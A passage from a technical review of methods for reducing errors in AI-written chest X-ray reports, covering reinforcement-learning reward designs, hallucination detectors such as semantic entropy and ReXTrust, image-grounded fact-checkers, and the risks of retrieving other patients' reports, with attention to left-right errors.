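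The reward must also depend on whether the report gives the correct side. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, reward agreement with the 14 CheXpert labels, which don't record side. Their method gives more weight to informative words than to stock phrases such as "there is". One version favours words that are unusual within the group of reports, so if some reports contain "left" and others "right", both words may get extra weight. But a report that swaps left and right gets the same label reward as a correct one, so the extra weight can't teach the model the correct side.

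Lu and colleagues chose training X-rays for which ten sampled reports disagreed about the findings, because those give the model the most to learn from. With a fifth of the available training examples, the method reached an F1 of 0.516 for the 14 labels on MIMIC-CXR. However, it gives low priority to X-rays that the model consistently misreads.

Rewards for consistency can also miss invented findings. In *Aligning Findings with Diagnosis* by Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), the model writes its findings, then a list of disease labels, and earns a reward if the two agree. This can prevent contradictions within a report, but the model also earns the reward when it includes the same invented effusion in both places. Separate rewards for matching the radiologist's labels are needed to discourage such errors.

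### VALOR

Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025) tried to reward use of the image directly. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* introduced their method, VALOR, which trains LLaVA-Med with GRPO in two stages.

1. The model earns rewards for wording similar to the radiologist's report. At intervals, it also earns rewards for matching the disease labels and medical terms.
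2. A frozen disease classifier turns the X-ray into a vector, and the method compares this with a vector for each report the model has written. The report closest to the image gets a visual reward of 1, the furthest gets 0 and the others fall in between. This stage trains the projection that translates visual features for the language model.

In the second stage, the reward for a report is

(1 − λ) · text reward + λ · visual reward.

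The model did best when λ was between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows results on IU-Xray, a smaller public collection. METEOR, like ROUGE-L, measures similarity to the wording of the radiologist's report.

| Training of LLaVA-Med | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| Rewards for text only | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Full VALOR | 33.1 | 36.9 |

The text rewards account for 94% of the improvement in ROUGE-L over fine-tuning, which is unsurprising because ROUGE-L was one of those rewards. Wording scores are also a poor measure of the visual stage, since they hardly change when a report names the wrong side.

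The F1 for disease labels, which depends more on the image, rose from 38.6% for the original LLaVA-Med to 57.2% for full VALOR. There is no matching figure for the model trained only on text rewards, so it's unclear how much the visual stage contributed. In one published example, that model correctly reported an opacity at the base of the right lung but added one on the left. Full VALOR reported the right-sided opacity and described the left lung as mostly clear. A single example can't show how often this happens.

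### Counting errors in the reward

In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) trained a model called UniRG-CXR, first optimising a mixture of three metrics for wording, disease labels and medical terms. They then added a reward of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clinical errors that a language model counts in the report. On MIMIC-CXR, errors per report fell steadily with this extra reward and fluctuated without it, so raising the other metrics was evidently not enough to reduce errors.

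Four radiologists then reviewed reports from UniRG-CXR and three other models, with the X-rays in front of them.

| Model | All errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The radiologists' review is better evidence than a metric that was part of the reward. UniRG-CXR's lead over GPT-5 was small for errors overall but larger for false findings. The four models differ in much more than reinforcement learning, though, and the radiologists didn't review a version of UniRG-CXR trained only with fine-tuning. The published categories don't separate findings reported on the wrong side of the body from other false findings.

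Liu and colleagues also gave the model the patient's previous X-ray and report when they were available. This is an alternative to suppressing mentions of earlier scans, because the model then has an earlier scan to compare with the current one.

### Rewarding a finding in its place

The reward that comes closest to testing binding depends on both what a model reports and the location it gives. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to list regions of the chest before writing its report. For each region, the model gives a name, box coordinates and a description of the findings.

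A program measures the overlap (IoU, the shared area divided by the combined area) between each box and the correct one for the region of that name. The reward is

R = R_location + [IoU > 0.25] · R_findings,

where the bracket equals 1 if the overlap is above 0.25 and 0 otherwise. A correct description therefore earns nothing if the box is in the wrong place. If the model locates both lungs correctly but swaps their findings, the descriptions won't match those for each region, and R_findings is low.

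To test the parts of the reward, the researchers trained versions of the model on a quarter of the data.

| Reward for the list of regions | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 21.2 |
| Findings only | 20.3 |
| Location only | 20.7 |
| Both | 23.7 |

With the location reward alone, the model drew accurate boxes but repeated the same findings for different regions. Musinguzi and colleagues attribute the low score for the findings reward to it reinforcing correct descriptions attached to the wrong regions. If so, training caused the misbinding. However, the paper lists the same scores on all five metrics for the findings reward and for a run with both rewards but no overlap requirement, so it isn't clear which run the scores belong to.

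With the full training data, rewarding the list of regions as well as the final report gave a RadGraph-F1 of 27.9, compared with 21.0 for rewarding the report alone. This fits the earlier finding that models do better on drawings when they state each object's position before its features. The researchers also saw fewer invented findings when they read the reports, but they don't give counts or a rate of laterality errors. Their method needs a box and a description for every region, which currently exist only for chest X-rays.

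## Trials of error detection, fact-checking and retrieval

Models still make errors after further training, so developers also try to catch errors in finished reports or to give the model better material before it writes. HalluCXR included two simple checks, a vote among models and a limit on length. Researchers adapted the four methods below from work on text-only models to handle images.

| Method | With text | With medical images |
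|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Ask the same question several times and distrust answers that vary | Also compare the findings in several reports on one X-ray |
| Hidden states | Train a classifier to recognise errors from the model's internal activations | Score each finding in a report separately |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Split the text into single claims and compare each with documents | Compare each claim with the image |
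| Retrieval | Add relevant documents to the prompt | Add reports on similar X-rays from other patients |

### Semantic entropy

A model can word the same answer in many ways. "Fluid around the right lung" and "right pleural effusion" have the same meaning, so counting different wordings would exaggerate the model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy avoids this by sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning. If a share P(C) of the answers falls into group C, the entropy is

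−Σ P(C) · log₁₀ P(C).

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to questions about scans, using 15 answers to each question. The model that answered the questions also judged which answers were equivalent.

Suppose a patient has a right pleural effusion and the question is which side it is on.

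| Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 15 left | 0 |
| 12 left, 3 right | 0.22 |
| 9 left, 6 right | 0.29 |
| 5 left, 5 right, 5 both sides | 0.48 |

A model that always swaps the sides gives the answers in the first row. Its entropy is zero, the same as for a model that answers "right" 15 times, because the formula measures only agreement among the answers. Strong models also make errors this consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions it got wrong every time.

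Wienholt and colleagues rejected questions with an entropy above 0.6 or, more strictly, above 0.3. Two groups of answers can't produce an entropy above log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, so neither limit suits a choice between left and right. A model that answered "left" nine times and "right" six times would pass even the strict filter.

They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions. With the strict filter, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but the filter rejected more than half the questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on the 499 questions that remained. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which doesn't match the results for the two datasets.)

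Much of the improvement came from rejecting the hardest type of question. The larger dataset had equal numbers of questions about the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4o got 13.6% of the abnormality questions right and about 70% or more of each of the other types. The filter rejected 114 of the 125 abnormality questions. Even if accuracy on each type had stayed the same, the change in the mix of question types would have raised overall accuracy from 59.0% to 72.6%, about two-thirds of the rise to 79.0%. For GPT-4.1, by the same calculation, the change in the mix accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the rise.

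The filter also let through consistent mistakes. GPT-4.1's answers to 31 abnormality questions were stable enough to pass, and 28 of them were wrong.

### Repeated sampling on X-ray reports

Full reports are harder to compare than short answers. Two reports on the same X-ray share many stock sentences, so they look alike overall even when they disagree about an important finding. General-purpose tools for comparing meanings also perform poorly on radiological language. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the repeated sampling but replaces entropy with a consistency score.

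For each X-ray, the model writes an original report and ten more samples. GREEN, the metric that uses a language model to count clinical errors, compares the original with each sample. With T samples, the uncertainty of the original is

(1/T) · Σ [1 − GREEN(original, sample t)].

Each sentence gets a separate score, which is the average share of its medical terms that are missing from the samples. RadGraph extracts the terms.

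Discarding the most uncertain 20% of reports from a model called RaDialog raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10%. The most uncertain sentence in a report was the least accurate in 82.9% of cases, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to confident hallucinations. Uncertainty had a correlation of −0.53 with the GREEN score across all reports, but only −0.08 for reports involving a pneumothorax, which can be an emergency.

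The sentence score uses the terms but not the relations between them, so it can miss misbinding even when the model is unsure about the sides. Suppose the original report is "Right pleural effusion. Left lower lobe opacity" and every sample is "Left pleural effusion. Right lower lobe opacity". All the terms in each original sentence appear somewhere in each sample, so the uncertainty is zero.

Semantic entropy gives mixed results on medical images. In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well several methods separated hallucinated phrases from supported ones. They used the AUROC (also called the AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models, semantic entropy scored 0.61 to 0.73 on MIMIC-CXR reports and 0.71 to 0.74 on open-ended questions from a smaller radiology dataset. Two language models had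 to agree on each label, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

*UniVRSE* (2025) attributes the weaker results on medical images to strong language priors, which make models overconfident. Several newer methods therefore use the image in calculating entropy. *VIHD* (2026) describes one that samples a second set of answers with some visual tokens masked and combines the two sets before calculating the entropy. In tests by Zou and colleagues, another such method, VASE, beat ordinary semantic entropy in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

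These methods may help when a confident answer comes from the language prior. They are less likely to help when a model consistently assigns an effusion to the wrong lung. If masking the image makes the model's answers vary between left and right, contrasting them with its answers to the original image would favour the wrong side even more strongly, as in contrastive decoding.

### How ReXTrust scores a finding

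A model's internal activations may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its wording. For text models, researchers train classifiers to recognise these signs. Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar (2024), in *ReXTrust*, applied the idea to MedVersa, a report-writing model, and scored findings instead of whole reports. The method has three steps:

1. It splits each report into single findings. "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" becomes three.
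2. For every token in a finding, it takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the token in MedVersa's 16th layer.
3. A small attention network combines these numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

GPT-4o created the training labels by comparing each finding with the radiologist's report. Any finding that the report didn't fully support counted as hallucinated. The researchers trained the network on 1,923 examinations of 231 patients and tested it on 424 examinations of 58 other patients.

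ReXTrust reached an AUROC of 0.875 on all findings and 0.896 on those that GPT-4o classed as clinically significant. RadFlag, which checks findings against repeated samples, scored 0.800. A simpler version of ReXTrust that scored each token separately and averaged the results reached 0.868, so most of the signal was in the individual tokens. Combining ReXTrust with RadFlag raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.882.

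The detector was weaker on findings that name a side. Hardy and colleagues calculated F1 scores for clinically significant findings with especially high or low risk scores, where the detector should be most reliable. The F1 was 0.91 for findings that mentioned pneumonia and 0.84 for pleural effusion, but 0.70 for "right" and 0.66 for "left". The last two scores don't measure laterality errors alone, because a finding that names a side can be wrong for other reasons.

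### Moving a detector to another model

ReXTrust can't simply be reused, because different models represent the same information in different ways. Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, retrained it on MAIRA-2 reports and tested it on reports from another model, CheXagent. They compared it with two verifiers of their own, which receive the report, the reason for the examination and other written context, but not the X-ray.

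| Detector | Input | AUROC, MAIRA-2 | AUROC, CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | Internal states | 0.819 | 0.411 |
| Verifier, 0.5 billion parameters | Text | 0.834 | 0.729 |
| Verifier, 3 billion parameters | Text | 0.841 | 0.754 |

ReXTrust did worse than chance on CheXagent's reports. It still had the highest accuracy of the three, 80.5%, because it marked every sentence as correct and 80.5% of them were.

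The verifiers' success without the X-ray shows that many errors follow patterns in the text. A verifier can learn that a model often gets certain findings wrong, or that one sentence makes the next unlikely, but it can't check which lung contains an effusion. Yet ReXTrust had no clear advantage over the larger verifier on MAIRA-2's sentences that mention a side. Both scored 0.739 on sentences with "right", and ReXTrust scored 0.710 to the verifier's 0.699 on those with "left". The samples were small, but ReXTrust may also rely largely on how plausible a statement is.

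In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) reused a detector trained on one model to find errors in another model's answers. They trained it on the internal states of LLaVA-1.5, using answers about everyday images, and every wrong word in these answers was marked. They then ran the second model's answers through LLaVA-1.5 and recorded both models' internal states for each word. They used these pairs to fit a linear map from the second model's states to LLaVA-1.5's. This takes many answers from the second model, but their errors don't need to be marked.

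After this translation, the detector reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.93 on five other models. It still raised many false alarms or missed many errors, partly because only about one word in 12 was wrong. On Qwen3.5-4B, its F1 was 47.8%, compared with 65.8% when GPT-6.1 Sol checked the answers against the images. GPT-6.1 Sol had helped create the labels, which may have favoured it. But a separate model that Shi and colleagues trained to check answers scored 64.5%, so a checker that receives the image seems to work better than a transferred detector.

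### Moving a detector to another hospital

All of ReXTrust's training and test X-rays came from the same Boston hospital, so its results don't show how well it would work elsewhere. Studies of text models suggest it could do worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors performed close to chance on data unlike their training data. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found similar drops in medical models. A detector for one of these models scored 0.954 on the type of question it was trained on and 0.474 on questions from a medical licensing exam.

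Some internal signals carry over between hospitals. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal states associated with invented comparisons to earlier scans. The researchers found this direction using MIMIC-CXR. Adjusting the model along it, without retraining, also lowered a measure of such comparisons by 37.3% on IU-Xray, a dataset from a different source. The method suppresses errors instead of detecting them, and it targets a habit of wording, so the result doesn't show that a signal for misread X-rays would also transfer.

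### Checking each finding against the image

Fact-checkers for text split a passage into single claims because one sentence can be partly right. "Right pleural effusion and left lower lobe opacity, no pneumothorax" contains three claims, and a checker can accept two and reject the third. Claims about a new X-ray can't be checked against documents, so Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim with the image (*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, 2025).

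A program first reduces each claim to a standard form that gives the finding, whether it is present, and its location. For example, "moderate pulmonary oedema on the right" becomes "pulmonary oedema, yes, right lung". This removes differences in wording but keeps the side. Another program finds the boundaries of 36 anatomical regions on the X-ray and so links each named location to a box.

To train the checker, the researchers altered real findings in three ways:

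- **Reversal:** "oedema" becomes "no oedema".
- **Relocation:** the oedema moves to a place where it appeared on some other X-ray.
- **Substitution:** a finding that the patient doesn't have, such as a lung cyst, replaces the oedema.

The training data included about 27 million false examples made from 1.6 million real ones. An image encoder and a text encoder learned to give an X-ray and its true findings similar vectors, and to separate the X-ray's vector from those of false findings. Another network learned to classify each finding as real or false and to output a box marking its location.

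When the checker receives a new report, a program compares the predicted box with the location named in the report. If the report puts a right effusion on the left, the two boxes should lie in opposite lungs. Even a rough box reveals this error, an advantage over metrics that compare only the names of findings.

The checker's verdicts were 90% to 94% accurate on four collections of X-rays. Its boxes had an average overlap of 0.49 to 0.57 with the correct ones, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for MAIRA-2. The published results don't include a separate score for findings on the wrong side.

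The accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most of the examples were false. One collection, MS-CXR, had 24,338 altered findings and 2,247 real ones. If the test set had the same mix, a checker that rejected every finding would be 92% accurate, close to the reported 94%. The result on VinDr-CXR is stronger evidence because the checker reached 90%, while rejecting everything would give about 73%.

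Mahmood and colleagues also used the checker to score reports from seven models. They averaged the scores over each model's reports on each collection. These averages had a concordance of 0.997 with scores based on the correct findings, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging can hide mistakes, because error scores that are too high for some reports can cancel out scores that are too low for others. The result suggests that the checker could be used to compare report-writing models without reference reports, but it doesn't show that a radiologist could rely on the checker to assess a particular sentence.

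This kind of checker also can't detect omissions, because it starts from the findings in the report. Mahmood and colleagues leave omissions to future work.

### Do altered reports contain realistic errors?

The altered findings probably differ from the mistakes models make. In HalluCXR, models tended to invent common findings such as effusions and opacities. A random substitution may produce a lung cyst, which a checker could learn to reject because it is rare. Random relocation also moves findings in many ways, while a model that confuses the viewer's left with the patient's left swaps the sides. Shi and colleagues raised the same concern about planted errors and built their benchmark entirely from answers that models wrote.

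Zou and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds of error. Their own method, CLEAR, checks whether a phrase depends on the relevant part of the image. It splits a report into phrases and uses MAIRA-2 to find the region each one describes. It blurs that region and has the original model write the report again. If the phrase "right effusion" still appears after CLEAR blurs the base of the right lung, the model may not have based it on the image. CLEAR combines this evidence with a measure of how well the phrase matches the image before and after blurring.

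The table gives AUROCs for phrases in reports that the models wrote on MIMIC-CXR.

| Model | Semantic entropy | VASE | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.734 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.729 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Lingshu | 0.628 | 0.652 | 0.750 |
| Qwen | 0.610 | 0.625 | 0.684 |

The researchers also wrote a set of 100 correct phrases and 100 altered ones, with changes to the side, the severity, the finding or whether it was present. On the phrases in this set that came from reports, CLEAR scored 0.801 and RadFlag scored 0.767. RadFlag had scored 0.586 to 0.703 on the models' own MIMIC-CXR reports. Planted errors may be easier to detect, at least for RadFlag, although the two tests also used different labels. The published scores don't separate side swaps from the other changes.

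Whether CLEAR would catch a side swap depends on the region it blurs. Suppose the model reports a right-sided effusion on the left. If MAIRA-2 marks the left lung, blurring leaves the effusion visible and the model probably repeats the phrase, which raises the phrase's risk score. If MAIRA-2 marks the actual effusion, blurring may make the model drop the phrase, so the false statement would appear to depend on the image. Phrases about normal findings are also a problem, because the model often repeats "no pneumothorax" after blurring even when it is true.

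### Adding other patients' reports to the prompt

Retrieval systems for X-rays look up reports on stored images that resemble a new X-ray. An image encoder turns the new X-ray into a vector, which the system compares with the vectors of the stored X-rays. The system then adds the reports on the closest matches, often three, to the prompt as examples.

Salmè, Siciliano and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG*, tested this on MIMIC-CXR with LLaVA-Med. The scores are F1 for the 14 CheXpert labels.

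| Prompt | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.255 | 0.470 |
| X-ray and similar patients' reports | 0.498 | 0.477 |
| X-ray, reports and keywords from the image | 0.502 | 0.488 |

Retrieval nearly doubled the score without fine-tuning but hardly changed it with fine-tuning, probably because retrieval and fine-tuning both teach the model what radiology reports look like and which findings are common. The keywords were short phrases that an image encoder matched to the X-ray, and the prompt included an instruction to favour sentences that contained them. Salmè and colleagues meant this to filter out findings that belonged only to the other patients, but it improved the scores by at most about 0.01.

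*AR-RRG* (2026) proposes using anatomy to guide retrieval, because a whole report often covers several parts of the chest, only some of which resemble the new image. *RA-RRG* (2025) describes a system that retrieves short phrases and has a language model turn them into a report. The F1 for disease labels was 0.588 for the retrieved phrases and 0.585 for the finished reports, so retrieval errors mostly passed into the reports. Only 52% of the positive labels in the retrieved phrases were correct.

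### Findings copied from the wrong patient

Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured how often a model copied findings from retrieved reports when the new patient didn't have them. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, giving it no other reports, three reports on similar X-rays, or three deliberately unsuitable reports. A finding counted as copied if it appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's report on the new X-ray.

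| Reports in the prompt | F1 for findings | Any unsupported finding | Copied finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% | 0% |
| Similar X-rays | 0.402 | 80% | 76% |
| Unsuitable | 0.043 | 98% | 98% |

Some unsupported findings would match a retrieved report by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers compared reports the model wrote without retrieval with the reports it would have received. They found a match in 18% of cases, far below the 76% with retrieval. The copying was often word for word. With similar X-rays, 95% of the model's reports contained at least eight consecutive words from a retrieved report that weren't in the radiologist's. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent", a detail of another patient's history.

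Retrieval therefore doubled the F1 but also more than doubled the share of reports with an unsupported finding. Both rose because the retrieved reports gave the model many more findings to mention, some right and some wrong. Retrieval would have looked like a clear success if only F1 had been reported.

Normal X-rays were especially at risk. For 24 of the 28, at least one retrieved report described an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which they say responds more to anatomy and how the image was taken than to disease. The mix of stored cases may be a simpler explanation. If 72% of the stored cases were abnormal, as in the test set, three cases chosen at random would include an abnormal one 98% of the time, or for about 27 of the 28 normal X-rays. If 10% were abnormal, this would happen 27% of the time. A hospital could reduce the risk by storing more normal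 cases.

Keeping only the most similar X-rays may not help, because cases with copied errors had almost the same similarity scores as the others. Keeping only reports whose disease labels partly matched the new X-ray worked better in a simulation. This filter cut the unsupported findings available to copy from 2.18 to 0.84 per X-ray, while still covering 60% of the real findings. But the simulation used the correct labels, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient. A classifier would have to predict them, and its errors would affect which reports the model received.

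These results come from a small test of an older general-purpose model, with only 400 stored cases to choose from. A specialised model might copy less, and a larger collection might supply better matches. Salmè and colleagues used a much larger collection but didn't count copied findings, so their results don't settle the question.

Neither study measured whether retrieval changes which side the model reports for a finding. Suppose the new patient has a right effusion and the most similar X-ray shows a left one. If the model copies "left pleural effusion", the CheXpert labels count the effusion as correct, so the copied error raises the F1. The filter based on matching labels would also accept the retrieved report. Researchers could test this directly by swapping "left" and "right" in the retrieved reports, leaving the new X-ray unchanged, and counting how often the model changes the side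 in its own report.
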